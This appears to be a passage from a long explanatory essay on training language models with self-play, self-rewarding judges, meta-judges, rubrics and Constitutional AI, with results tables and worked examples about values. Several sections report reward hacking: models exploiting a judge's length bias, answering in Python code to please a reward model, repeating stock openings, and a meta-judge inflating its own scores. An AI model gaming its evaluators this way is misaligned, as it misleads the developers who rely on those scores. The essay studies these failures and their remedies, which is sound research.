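Swamy and colleagues also argue that the minimax winner never leaves a significant part of the population consistently unhappy. This is plausible for a cycle or an exact tie, but it can't be right in general. If 51% of people prefer one of two responses, the other 49% get the response they like less in every conversation. This follows from the last property above, because scores can always explain a choice between two responses, and the policy that maximises the score always gives the higher-scoring one. Even a cycle offers limited protection, since each person in the three-person example gets their least favourite response a third of the time.

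Munos and colleagues make the related argument that the equilibrium reflects the diversity of preferences better than a reward model does. In their example, a slight change in the proportions of three types of people shifts the equilibrium slightly but makes the reward-maximising policy jump from one response to another. But the preferences in this example form a cycle. When the population is split over two responses, the equilibrium jumps too.

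For values, this means that a minority view survives in the policy's answers only where the majority has no single favourite. If 51% of annotators would tell bereaved people only the gentler part of the truth, the equilibrium policy always does so, whereas SPIN would keep the proportions found in its dataset. How strongly people feel makes no difference, since the preference model records how many would choose each response and not how much they would mind the other one. The prompt can help, because a preference model may give a different verdict when a user has asked for bluntness. Users who say nothing about themselves get the majority's answer. (Whether a majority ought to settle such questions is a separate matter.)

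A KL penalty softens the result, as it does in training on a reward model. The minority's share then depends on the strength of the penalty, which developers usually choose to keep training stable.

### How self-play looks for the equilibrium

Swamy and colleagues show that one policy is enough to solve the two-player game. Because the game is symmetric, two copies that start out identical get the same update at every step, so the second is redundant. In practice, the policy produces several responses, the preference model compares them, and each response's share of wins becomes its reward.

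Swamy and colleagues tested this on small choice problems and simulated robots, and left language models to later work. When they combined three groups whose preferences formed a cycle over three options, self-play found the minimax winner almost exactly, while training on a reward model always converged on a single option. Self-play did less well on some tasks when the researchers flipped some of the preference judgments at random. Unlike a reward model, their method had no way to average out this noise.

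Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, brought the idea to language models under the name SPPO. It follows a classic rule for playing repeated games, the multiplicative-weights update:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y|x) \propto \pi_t(y|x)\,\exp\big(\eta\,\mathcal{P}(y \succ \pi_t \mid x)\big)$$

Here 𝒫(y ≻ π<sub>t</sub> | x) is the chance that response *y* beats a response drawn from the current policy, and η sets the step size. Each step raises the probability of responses that win more often than average and lowers that of the others.

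In the worked cycle, a policy that starts with equal probabilities first moves towards A, which wins 57% of the time against that mixture, counting a match against itself as half a win. As A becomes more common, C starts to win more often, then B, then A again. The policy circles the equilibrium without settling there. Wu and colleagues' convergence theorem is therefore about the average of the policies from rounds 1 to *T*. With a suitable step size and exact updates, the average policy's distance from equilibrium shrinks in proportion to 1/√*T*.

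Using that average would mean keeping every past policy, and *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (2024) calls the storage and inference compute this requires prohibitive. Wu and colleagues instead tested the policy from the latest round, which the theorem doesn't cover. When Liu and colleagues ran several such methods on an artificial game with three options, the latest policy reached the true equilibrium only with their own method, COMAL. COMAL solves the game with a KL penalty, makes the solution the new reference model, and repeats. They proved that the latest policy then converges if each step is exact and some equilibrium gives positive probability to every response the starting model can produce.

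Munos and colleagues had already proved that the latest policy converges in the penalised game if its opponent is a blend of the current policy and the reference model. They trained models to summarise online posts and had a large language model, PaLM 2, judge the results. The model trained by pure self-play won 49% of its comparisons with one trained on a reward model. Giving the reference model a small weight in the opponent raised the figure to 60%, while using the starting model alone as the opponent lowered it to 15%. Munos and colleagues warn that this is not a fair comparison with reward models, because the two approaches relied on different trained judges. The comparison among opponents is more informative, and it shows that, as in Go, playing only against an equal did not produce the best learner.

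### The results of SPPO

Wu and colleagues started from Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and ran three rounds, each on about 20,000 prompts. The model wrote five responses to each prompt. PairRM, a small preference model trained on human comparisons, compared them all, and the model then trained on the best and the worst. The training loss pushes log(π/π<sub>t</sub>) for each of these two responses towards η(win rate − 1/2).

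They compared SPPO with repeated rounds of DPO and of IPO, a related method that works with preference probabilities. The main test was AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with its own. The figures are win rates in per cent, adjusted for the judge's tendency to favour long answers:

| | SPPO | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.1 | 17.1 | 17.1 |
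| Round 1 | 24.8 | 23.8 | 23.8 |
| Round 2 | 26.9 | 24.2 | 21.1 |
| Round 3 | 28.5 | 22.3 | 20.1 |

A stronger starting model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, rose from 22.9% to 38.8%. The gains were small on tests with known answers. The Mistral model's average on the Open LLM Leaderboard went from 65.7 to 66.8 in the second round, then fell to 66.4 in the third.

These results show that a small preference model can be used to improve a larger language model, as judged by another, stronger language model. They don't test values, and they give little evidence about cyclic preferences, since all three methods used PairRM's judgments and differed mainly in their loss functions.

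The experiment also contains a case of judge hacking. When PairRM was the judge, the third-round IPO model beat the third-round SPPO model, but GPT-4 Turbo ranked them the other way round. The IPO model's answers had grown from about 1,700 characters to 2,760, and Wu and colleagues believe it had exploited PairRM's bias toward long answers. SPPO's answers grew less, to about 2,160. Wu and colleagues argue that SPPO had not over-optimised, because choosing the best of 16 answers with PairRM still raised its AlpacaEval score. That suggests PairRM was still a useful guide after three rounds, but the benefit from each round was shrinking.

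### When the model also sets the questions

These methods take their prompts from a dataset. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) has the model write the prompts too. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct plays two roles. As the *Challenger* it writes a task, and as the *Solver* it writes several answers, which a reward model scores. The Solver's reward is the score, and the Challenger's is minus the average score of the answers, so the Challenger is rewarded for finding tasks that the Solver does badly. Both roles have a KL penalty, which discourages the Challenger from writing meaningless strings.

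This pure contest sometimes degenerated into what the researchers call "adversarial nonsense", because the Challenger gains from any task that leads to low scores, even if it is incoherent rather than difficult, and the Solver gains from any answer the reward model scores highly, even if it doesn't help. With one reward model, the Solver learned to answer most requests in Python code, even when code was clearly useless.

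Kuba and colleagues therefore added a quality reward. A frozen copy of the starting model gives each exchange up to seven points, one for each criterion it meets, such as whether the task is clear, whether the answer addresses the core of the task, and whether the user would probably like the style. Both roles receive these points, so the game is no longer zero-sum. The Challenger still gains when the reward model gives the answer a low score, but it now also earns points for setting sensible tasks. The researchers found that, with this reward, training could continue more or less indefinitely.

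*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* reports how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's. Ties count separately, so a model compared with itself would win a third of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning on a dataset of prompts reached 40.9%, the pure contest 40.1%, and the version with the quality reward 40.6%. When self-play started from the model already trained on the dataset, the version with the quality reward rose to 43.1%, while the pure contest fell to 40.0%. The gains were largest on open-ended conversation, and performance on one set of typical chatbot queries got worse. A version of the paper listed for the 2026 ICLR conference also reports improvement on mathematics and coding.

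The printed examples show the Challenger making tasks harder by adding conditions. After 1,000 steps it asks for a submarine that can dive to 100 metres on a single scuba tank. The Solver replies with a neatly organised design but gives the pressure at that depth as about 1,000 times that at sea level, when the true figure is about 11 times. A reward model that judges by general impression can easily miss such an error. Kuba and colleagues acknowledge that, where no program can verify answers, the reward model's judgement limits how good the trained model can become. They also found that rising rewards from the reward model that had encouraged answers in Python did not lead to better results on AlpacaEval, whichever training method they used.

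### How long does a fixed judge stay useful?

Self-play searches for the policy that is best according to the preference model, even where that model is wrong. A small error can decide the outcome. Suppose that 55% of people prefer A to B, but the preference model estimates 49%. The equilibrium policy then always gives B, and a better algorithm only reaches B more reliably. PairRM's bias toward long answers suggests that training on preferences directly, without scores, doesn't avoid reward hacking, although Munos and colleagues hoped it might.

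The most detailed recent evidence comes from ordinary reward models, so it applies to preference games only by analogy. In both cases, though, a policy trains against a fixed network that has learned from a limited set of human comparisons. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on each of two tasks, counselling and writing short stories. The reward model for counselling was based on the preferences of clinical psychologists. Throughout training, they also tested the 35-billion-parameter model on separate benchmarks.

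The reward model's score rose steadily on both tasks, while the benchmark scores rose at first and then fell. By the end, about 60% of counselling replies began with "Okay", up from almost none at the start, and nearly every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. A single reply that begins with "Okay" is harmless, but a model that scores one reply at a time cannot detect that most of the others begin the same way.

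Their remedy, called Dynalize, adds a second judge whose criteria change during training. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent responses along with their scores, looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to encourage, and writes at most one new penalty. A smaller model then checks every response against the current list of penalties, and each match lowers the response's score by half a point. Penalties that no longer apply drop off the list.

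| | Best benchmark score | Score at step 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Stories, reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Stories, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 |

The penalties raised the peak and slowed the decline without stopping it. In the counselling test, the language model that wrote the penalties also graded the replies, which may have biased the grades in the method's favour. But a second grader's scores showed much the same decline when training used no penalties, from 3.85 to 3.54.

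Baldo and colleagues also tried to repair the reward model. They supplemented the original 30,000 comparisons with about 15,000 that targeted the bad habits they had found, then retrained the reward model and started again. The benchmark score rose and fell as before, and most of the resulting bad habits were different from the earlier ones. The old and new reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons, at 78.5% and 78.6%. This test measures accuracy on responses already collected, while training leads the policy towards responses that the reward model scores wrongly. Longer conversations with a simulated patient did not prevent the decline either.

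The evolving penalties add a judgement that the reward model lacks, but that judgement comes from another language model. It works best on habits that are easy to recognise across many responses, such as stock openings and repeated words. If the reward model gave high scores to comforting half-truths, the model writing the penalties could penalise them only if it classed them as a fault, and it might have the same bias.

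## How do self-rewarding models train on their own judgements?

A frozen preference model stays useful only while the policy's answers resemble those the preference model was trained on. One way to address this is to make the policy its own judge, so that the two change together. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had a single language model write answers, score them and train on the scores, then repeated the process with the new version. Because judging an answer is itself an instruction-following task, they hoped that a model that got better at following instructions would also get better at judging, so that each round would begin with a better judge than the last.

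### One round of training

Yuan and colleagues produced their first model, M1, by supervised fine-tuning of Llama 2 70B, a pretrained model from Meta, on two sets of examples. Both sets drew on Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations in which people wrote and ranked the answers. One contained 3,200 prompts with top-ranked human answers. The other contained examples of judging an answer by writing a brief justification and a score out of 5. Open Assistant has rankings but no scores, so the researchers had a model trained on the 3,200 answers write the justifications and scores. They kept these only where the scores put the answers in the same order as the human rankings, which left 1,630 training examples.

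Each round of self-reward then has five steps:

1. *Prompts.* A model writes new prompts in the style of the human ones. The trained model can do this itself, but in the main experiment a fixed model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, wrote them in advance to save time.
2. *Answers.* The current model writes four answers to each prompt.
3. *Scores.* The same model scores every answer three times, and the average counts.
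4. *Pairs.* The best and worst answers form a pair. If their scores are equal, the prompt drops out.
5. *Update.* DPO trains the model on the pairs, and the result starts the next round.

M1's judgements supplied 3,964 pairs of winning and losing answers for training M2, and M2's judgements supplied 6,942 for training M3. The losing answers were essential. When the researchers instead added 11,254 answers with perfect scores for the model to imitate, it did no better than before.

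The scoring instructions give one point each for relevance, for covering a substantial part of the question, for answering its basic elements usefully, for a clear and well-organised reply in the manner of an AI assistant, and for an expert answer tailored to the user. None is specifically for honesty or avoiding harm. Whether a comforting half-truth counts as "useful" depends on how the model interprets that word.

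No person judged the answers in these pairs, but training still relied on outside help after M1. Llama 2-Chat, which wrote the prompts, had learned from more than a million human annotations. Claude 2, another company's model, compared successive versions on 253 prompts to decide when to stop each round.

### What two rounds achieved

On 256 test prompts, M2 beat M1 in 55.5% of comparisons and lost 11.7%, with ties making up the rest. M3 then beat M2 by 47.7% to 12.5%. Other measures moved as follows:

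| | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, win rate against GPT-4 Turbo (%) | 9.94 | 15.38 | 20.44 |
| MT-Bench, out of 10 | 6.78 | 7.01 | 7.25 |
| Average length of an answer (characters) | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| Pairs of answers ordered as people ordered them (%) | 78.7 | 80.4 | 81.7 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics (%) | 60.3 | 59.3 | 57.7 |

These results are from early 2024, when M3's score put it above Claude 2 and one version of GPT-4. GPT-4 graded the head-to-head comparisons and the first two rows of the table. The only human check covered just 50 prompts. The researchers compared the answers themselves, without knowing which model had written them, and also preferred the later versions by growing margins.

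M3's answers were more than twice as long as M1's. These AlpacaEval figures, unlike those for SPPO, are not adjusted for length. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may explain part of the gain.

The evidence that the model became a better judge is also weak. A model trained without the judging examples ordered 65.1% of pairs as people did, and adding those examples raised this by 13.6 points. Two rounds of self-reward added three more points, a difference that chance could produce on a test of only 541 examples. When Yuan and colleagues left the judging examples out, the model gave nearly everything a 4. Only 541 pairs were left after the first round, and the resulting models were much weaker. The loop needed human rankings to make the model's own judgements usable.

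Self-reward did not improve the model's answers to AlpacaEval's mathematics and logic questions. Yuan and colleagues concluded that their training mainly helps a model make better use of what it already knows. They ran no safety tests, so the experiment doesn't show what happened to the model's values.

### A judge of the judge

In this method, DPO trains the model to write better answers, and its judging improves only as a side effect. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) adds training for judging. The same model writes answers, judges them, and compares its own judgements as a "meta-judge".

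For each prompt, the model writes seven answers and judges each of them eleven times. The researchers pick the answer whose scores vary most, because the judge is least certain about it. The meta-judge then compares pairs of judgements of that answer, in both orders, and decides which one applies the scoring instructions more accurately. These comparisons are used to rate each judgement, much as chess players are rated from their games, and DPO trains the model to prefer the top-rated judgement to the bottom one. Pairs of answers still train the model to write better answers. To keep answers from getting longer, the preferred answer in each pair is the shortest of the high-scoring ones and the rejected answer is the longest of the low-scoring ones.

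Four rounds of training with a meta-judge raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 22.9% to 39.4%, while its answers stayed close to 2,000 characters. Self-rewarding training with the same length control but no meta-judge reached 35.5%. SPPO, which used verdicts from PairRM, a small outside judge, had reached 38.8% from the same starting model. On this test, the model's own verdicts worked about as well as PairRM's.

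But the judge improved little. On 170 pairs of answers, its agreement with GPT-4 rose from 56.0% to 57.4%. Its agreement with human rankings rose in the early rounds and then fell.

The meta-judge also developed a bias towards higher scores. It preferred the judgement that gave the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 97.7% in the second. Training on these verdicts raised the judge's average score from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, and the judge began to give scores such as 4.75 and 4.9, although the instructions call for whole points. Its scores were so close to the maximum that they barely separated good answers from better ones. The researchers trained the judge only in the first two rounds and trained only the model's answers in the last two.

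The meta-judge was supposed to catch the judge's mistakes, but it had no outside evidence to show when a high score was undeserved. A further judge above it would have the same problem. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026), a survey of such methods, lists shared model biases among the unsolved problems, along with cost and sensitivity to prompt wording.

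### Checking the judge against its earlier self

A self-rewarding model has to pick a winner even when two answers are equally good. The choice is then mostly noise, but DPO trains the model on it as if it were a real preference, and the trained model judges the next round. Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, try to reduce the effect of this noise by measuring how much the judge agrees with its previous version.

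They worked with models of seven or eight billion parameters, which were poor at scoring answers on instruction. They therefore used the score built into DPO, log(π<sub>t</sub>/π<sub>0</sub>), with the original model as the reference. (*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a simpler relative, the model's own log-probability, which rewards whatever the model already finds plausible.)

The current model and the previous one each rank five answers to a prompt, which gives ten pairs. If the two rankings agree on eight pairs, the consistency for that prompt is 0.8. The average over all prompts, *C*, enters the loss:

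$$-C\log\sigma(d) - (1-C)\log\sigma(-d)$$

Here *d* is the winner's score minus the loser's under the model being trained. The loss is lowest where σ(*d*) = *C*, so *C* = 0.8 trains the model toward preferring the winner 80% of the time, and *C* = 0.5 trains it toward no preference. Ordinary DPO is the case *C* = 1, in which a larger *d* always lowers the loss.

Wang and colleagues tested both methods on questions in science, everyday reasoning and mathematics. All of these have known answers, so no judge's taste affects the results. The table gives average accuracy in per cent for Llama-3:

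| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-reward | 80.24 | 80.99 | 80.71 | 79.32 | 75.55 | 68.59 |
| CREAM | 80.24 | 81.72 | 83.37 | 83.65 | 83.08 | 82.73 |

Plain self-reward gained less than a point in its first round and lost more than twelve over the next four. Its rankings were unstable, with a consistency of 0.39 after the first round, below the 0.5 that two random rankings would average. With CREAM, consistency was 0.73 after the first round and 0.92 after the second.

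The older and weaker Llama-2 benefited less. Its score started at 49.4%. Two rounds of plain self-reward lowered it to 40.1%, while CREAM raised it to 50.5%. An outside reward model, with help from the answer keys, raised it to 59.4%. For Llama-3, however, two rounds of CREAM did slightly better than the outside reward.

Consistency is a good test for noise but a poor one for bias, because CREAM filters out judgements that vary between versions of a model and keeps the consistent ones, including those that are mistaken. For example, if every version ranks the softer reply to a grieving friend first, CREAM does not weaken the training on such prompts, whether or not softer replies serve bereaved people better.

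### Why the gains run out

Even if the judge makes no mistakes, the answers it compares become closer in quality over time. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tracked the winning and losing answers through four rounds with Llama-3.1-8B. Both improved, but the losing answers improved faster, and the gap in quality, as graded by GPT-4o-mini, shrank to about a ninth of its original size.

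This slows DPO for a reason visible in its gradient, the direction in which training changes the model's weights:

$$\nabla L = -\tau\,\big(1-\sigma(\hat r)\big)\,\big[\nabla\log\pi(y_w|x) - \nabla\log\pi(y_l|x)\big]$$

The factor with *r̂*, the score gap the model already gives the pair, is always between 0 and 1. The bracket contains the change that makes the winning answer more likely minus the change that makes the losing answer more likely. When the two answers are nearly the same, these changes nearly cancel, as in SPIN, and the model stops learning.

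The proposed remedy pairs responses from models at different stages of training. The losing response usually comes from the original model, and the winning one can come from a temporary "future" model, made by training the current model a step further. With the same amount of computation, this method scored 29.4% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 19.7% for ordinary self-reward. It strengthens the training signal, but the current model still picks the winners, with no more information than before.

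Self-reward can therefore stall or make the model worse. The model stays roughly where it is if its answers become too similar or the scores reach their maximum, and it gets worse if errors in its verdicts build up. The model's own scores don't show which has happened. Plain self-reward made the model worse in the CREAM experiments, and it took an answer key to detect the decline.

### Judging one step at a time

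In *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) partly remedied the failure in mathematics by having the model judge each step of a solution, since a single score for a long solution gives little indication of where it went wrong. At each step, the model writes six possible next steps and compares them in pairs. The one that wins the most comparisons continues the solution, and the best and worst become a preference pair for DPO.

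Average accuracy over six sets of mathematics problems, in per cent, changed as follows. M1 is again the model before any self-reward:

| | M1 | M2 | M3 | M4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B model, whole answers | 51.9 | 50.2 | 51.1 | 53.1 |
| 7B model, single steps | 51.3 | 53.8 | 54.2 | 55.7 |
| 72B model, whole answers | 57.1 | 58.7 | 58.5 | 55.8 |
| 72B model, single steps | 55.9 | 59.4 | 59.3 | 60.6 |

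The gains are less solid than they look from the averages, because two of the six sets are competitions with only 30 and 40 problems. For the larger model, eight more correct answers in these competitions account for about four fifths of the improvement from M1 to M4.

Zhang and colleagues also used two other models to train the judge. They first trained a reward model on PRM800k, a public collection of labelled reasoning steps, and used it to pick pairs of good and bad steps. OpenAI's o1 then wrote judgements of these pairs, and the researchers kept 4,679 on which the two models agreed, most of them for training and the rest for testing. This is a sound way to teach judging in mathematics, where a step is either valid or not, but agreement between two models about values would show only that they share an opinion.

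### Principles in place of a win condition

The scoring instructions in these experiments are a few general sentences about helpfulness. Developers can also write down what they want a model to value and have it judge by those values. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic developed this idea in *Constitutional AI* (2022). They wanted to train a model to refuse harmful requests without any human labels for harm, so they wrote around ten principles instead.

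Training has two stages. The first begins with a model trained with human feedback to be helpful and nothing else. It answers prompts that crowdworkers wrote to provoke harmful responses. When asked for help hacking a neighbour's wifi, for example, it suggests an app. The model is then told to identify ways in which its answer is "harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous, or illegal", and it writes that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. When told to rewrite its answer, it advises against hacking. The cycle can repeat, each time with a principle drawn at random. A pretrained model then learns from the final rewrites by supervised fine-tuning.

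In the second stage, the resulting model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. A language model then answers a multiple-choice question about which is better according to one of the principles. Its choices, together with human comparisons for helpfulness, are used to train a preference model, which supplies the reward for training the policy by reinforcement learning.

Crowdworkers preferred the result to models trained on human labels for harm. But the comparison somewhat favoured the new method, because the crowdworkers who supplied the earlier labels had tended to reward evasive answers, while those who judged the final models were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies.

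Constitutional AI is a more cautious design than self-reward. People still decide what counts as helpful, and the preference model stays fixed during reinforcement learning, so the judge can't change along with the policy. But the policy can still exploit a fixed judge, as happened with PairRM.

Anyone can read ten principles and object to one, which is much harder when the values are implicit in tens of thousands of preference labels. Bai and colleagues admit that they chose their principles in a fairly ad hoc way for research, and they argue that a wider group of people should rewrite such principles in future.

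### Criteria for a single conversation

Ten principles have to cover every conversation, so they are broad. HealthBench, a test from OpenAI, instead has a separate list of criteria for each of its 5,000 medical conversations. Physicians supplied the criteria, about eleven per conversation on average. Ye, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning*, used 4,000 of these conversations to train Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with the model as its own judge.

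The model writes four replies to each conversation, then decides for every reply and every criterion whether the reply meets it. The reward is

$$S = \frac{\text{points for all criteria met}}{\text{total of all positive points}}$$

with results below 0 counted as 0. Some criteria carry negative points, for faults. If a list has two good features worth 5 and 3 points and a fault worth −4, a reply with the first feature and the fault scores (5 − 4)/8 = 0.125. Training then makes replies likelier if they score above the average of their group of four.

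Ye and colleagues kept the 1,000 hardest conversations for testing and had GPT-4.1 grade the replies. Qwen3-32B's score rose from 0.147 to 0.446 when a frozen copy of the model acted as judge during training, and to between 0.486 and 0.500 when the model being trained was its own judge. GPT-5 scored 0.462. Most of the gain therefore came from training on the physicians' criteria, and letting the judge change along with the policy added about 0.05. Model-generated criteria also helped, but less. The researchers also report that the replies became longer and less clear.

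This training relies on physicians' judgement for every conversation, because the model no longer has to decide what makes a good reply. It only checks whether a reply contains specific things, such as advice to seek urgent care. This is close to a question of fact, and closer to a win condition than any general instruction to be helpful. However, someone with the right knowledge has to write a list of criteria for each conversation.

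### How much does the text settle?

A written principle affects training only through the model that interprets it. Bai and colleagues describe their preference model as a distillation of "LM interpretations of a set of principles". Experiments on self-reward show that a judge can behave quite differently when the text changes, and that judges can differ in how they apply the same text.

Yuan and colleagues gave one model two sets of scoring instructions. Both asked for a mark out of 5, but one told the model to add up points and the other described five levels of quality. The model ranked 65.1% of pairs of responses in the same order as humans when it added up points, and 26.6% when it used the levels. So wording matters a great deal, at least for a model not trained as a judge, although some of the difference probably reflects how hard the format was for the model to follow.

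Ye and colleagues did the reverse, keeping the criteria and changing the judge. On the same physicians' lists, Qwen3-32B's replies to the hard conversations scored 0.147 when GPT-4.1 judged them, 0.250 when the open model Kimi-K2-Instruct did, and 0.288 when Qwen3-32B judged its own replies. GPT-4.1 agrees with physicians most often of the three, so much of the gap probably comes from lenient judges' errors rather than legitimate differences of interpretation. *MetaRubric* (2026) calls one such error "vacuous credit", in which a judge marks a criterion as met although the reply lacks the required information or action.

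Broad principles leave more to the judge's own preferences. Almost any reader would find that helping to hack a neighbour's wifi is harmful or illegal, so the text settles that case. But neither of the two replies to the grieving sister is illegal or false. A principle against harm could count against telling her that her brother might have lived, because it hurts, or against withholding it, because she may later feel deceived. The principle rules out a cruel reply and a lie, but the judge's existing preference decides between these two. Training then repeats that preference in thousands of similar conversations, although nothing in the constitution records the choice.

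A more specific principle could settle this case, for example by requiring a full answer to any direct question about a death. But its writers would then be making that choice for everyone, including people who ask hoping for reassurance.

### When the model writes the criteria too

Expert criteria are expensive, so some developers have tried to use fewer of them. Ye and colleagues describe how Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K2 model (2025) partly by having it compare pairs of its own answers against a small set of rubrics, which are lists of marking criteria. In research from 2026, models also write the rubrics. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the model being trained also does the research that produces the criteria for its next round of training.

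Letting a model write its own criteria gives up much of what made the physicians' lists useful, because a model rewarded for meeting its own criteria can write easy ones. *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) trains a model to write a rubric before each answer and rewards it for meeting that rubric. A format reward discourages rubrics with only a few trivial demands or many redundant ones, and a further reward goes to answers that meet a "golden" rubric from a separate dataset. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) treats reward hacking in general as overfitting to one brittle version of the criteria when many reasonable versions were possible.

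Self-written criteria also become less useful over time. *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026) points out that once every answer meets a criterion, it no longer separates good answers from bad, just as scores near 5 stopped doing so in the meta-judging experiment. The paper's method rewards the model for writing valid new criteria, with validity based on whether answers that meet them tend to be correct. This works where someone knows the correct answer, but nobody does in the conversation with the grieving sister. A model that prefers gentle replies could write "the reply is gentle" at the top of every list of criteria.

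## Can a model add anything to its values using only its own judgement?

A model that writes "the reply is gentle" at the top of its own list of criteria learns nothing new about bereaved people. The *data-processing inequality*, a theorem of information theory, makes the point precise. Let *V* be some fact about what people value, such as how often bereaved people want a full answer. Mutual information, written *I*, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose that a model *M*<sub>0</sub> generates and scores its own training data, so that *V* can affect the data only through *M*<sub>0</sub>. Then the model *M*<sub>1</sub> trained on that data satisfies

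$$I(V; M_1) \le I(V; M_0)$$

No amount of scoring, filtering or rewriting changes this if the model does all of it. (Prompts from real users are a partial exception, since the questions people ask reveal something about what they care about.)

Yet training of this kind sometimes works. CREAM, a self-rewarding method that compares a model's judgements with those of an earlier version, raised Llama-3's accuracy by more than three points without outside judgements.

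The two facts are compatible because the inequality ignores how much computation is required. The rules of Go already determine the best move in every position, but nobody can work it out from the rules alone. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) points out that, by the measures of classical information theory, AlphaZero learned next to nothing, because the game's rules and the training algorithm are short to write down. The paper proposes a different measure, *epiplexity*, of the structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data, and shows that computation can increase it. A mathematician who derives a theorem from known axioms gains knowledge in the same sense. For values, the question is whether a model has already learned more about good conduct than its replies show.

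### Checking an answer and finding one

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) starts from the observation that language models are often better at checking answers than at producing them. On this account, self-training teaches a model to produce answers it could already recognise as good.

Their simplest example of a check is the probability the model assigns to a whole answer. This is quick to calculate for a given answer by multiplying the probabilities of its successive words. Finding the answer with the highest probability is much harder, and no known method does it efficiently in every case. Suppose a model starts its reply with "Maybe" 60% of the time and "Yes" 40% of the time. After "Maybe" it has four equally likely ways to continue, and after "Yes" only one. A program that always picks the most likely next word starts with "Maybe" and produces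 an answer with a probability of 15%, although the answer starting with "Yes" has a probability of 40%.

*Sharpening* is training that moves probability towards the responses with the highest *self-reward*, a score that comes from the model alone. The self-reward can be the logarithm of the response's probability, a mark out of five, or the share of repeated attempts that reach the same final answer. One way to sharpen a model is to sample many responses to each prompt, keep the one with the highest self-reward, and train the model to imitate it. Another is reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, where the self-reward *r*<sub>self</sub> takes the place of the reward model's score. With τ again as the strength of the penalty (Huang and colleagues write β), the objective can be rearranged:

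$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r_{\text{self}}] - \tau D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{base}}) = \tau\log Z - \tau D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi^*), \qquad \pi^*(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y|x)\,e^{r_{\text{self}}(y|x)/\tau}}{Z}$$

*Z* is the number that makes the probabilities in π\* add up to 1, and it doesn't depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only between identical distributions, so the best policy is π\*, which is the base probability times exp(*r*<sub>self</sub>/τ), rescaled. As τ approaches zero, all the probability goes to the response the model scores highest.

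In practice, training can only promote responses that appear in the samples. Huang and colleagues measure this with a *coverage coefficient*, the average over prompts of 1/π<sub>base</sub>(y\*|x), where y\* is the response with the highest self-reward. If that response has a probability of 1 in 200 for every prompt, the coefficient is 200, and the model needs about 200 attempts to produce it once. They prove that in the hardest cases, the number of samples any such method needs grows at least in proportion to the coefficient. Methods that deliberately try unusual responses can do better for some kinds of model.

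They tested sharpening on mathematics, logic and science questions. Choosing the most likely of 50 sampled answers gave higher accuracy than taking one sample at random for every combination of model and task. Training the models on the chosen answers also raised accuracy. For Phi3.5-Mini, a small model from Microsoft, accuracy rose by about 19% on a set of hard mathematics problems and by about 2% on school mathematics, relative to picking the most likely word at each step. These figures come from the best point in each training run, which can only be identified with an answer key. Sharpening failed in some cases. When a model was poor at the task, its probabilities did not reliably indicate which answers were correct. With GPT-3.5, the most likely answers to school mathematics were short ones that left out the working, and more of them were wrong.

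### Three rounds without new information

When the self-reward is the log-probability, exp(*r*<sub>self</sub>/τ) equals π<sub>base</sub><sup>1/τ</sup>, so the best policy is proportional to π<sub>base</sub><sup>1 + 1/τ</sup>. With τ = 1, training squares every probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. In the example above, one round raises the probability of the "Yes" answer from 40% to 64%, and picking the most likely word at each step then produces that answer.

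Now suppose that a model has three ways of answering the woman who asks whether her brother would have lived. Half the time it says only that she could not have known. It gives a full answer 30% of the time and changes the subject 20% of the time. The training algorithm reads the self-reward afresh from the new model in every round:

| | Partial answer | Full answer | Change of subject |
|---|---|---|---|
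| Start | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| Round 1 | 0.658 | 0.237 | 0.105 |
| Round 2 | 0.866 | 0.112 | 0.022 |
| Round 3 | 0.983 | 0.017 | 0.001 |

Three rounds have nearly removed the full answer, which nearly perfects the model if bereaved people prefer the partial answer but makes it worse if they prefer the full one. The calculation is the same in both cases because it has no term for what they prefer.

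Squaring never changes how the responses rank by probability, so the model's second choice can't overtake its first, however many rounds follow. Small leads also grow. A model that prefers one of two replies by 51% to 49% gives it 78% of the time after five rounds and 99.4% after seven. Squaring leaves the probabilities unchanged only when every response with any probability has the same probability, and the slightest lead moves the model away from an exact tie.

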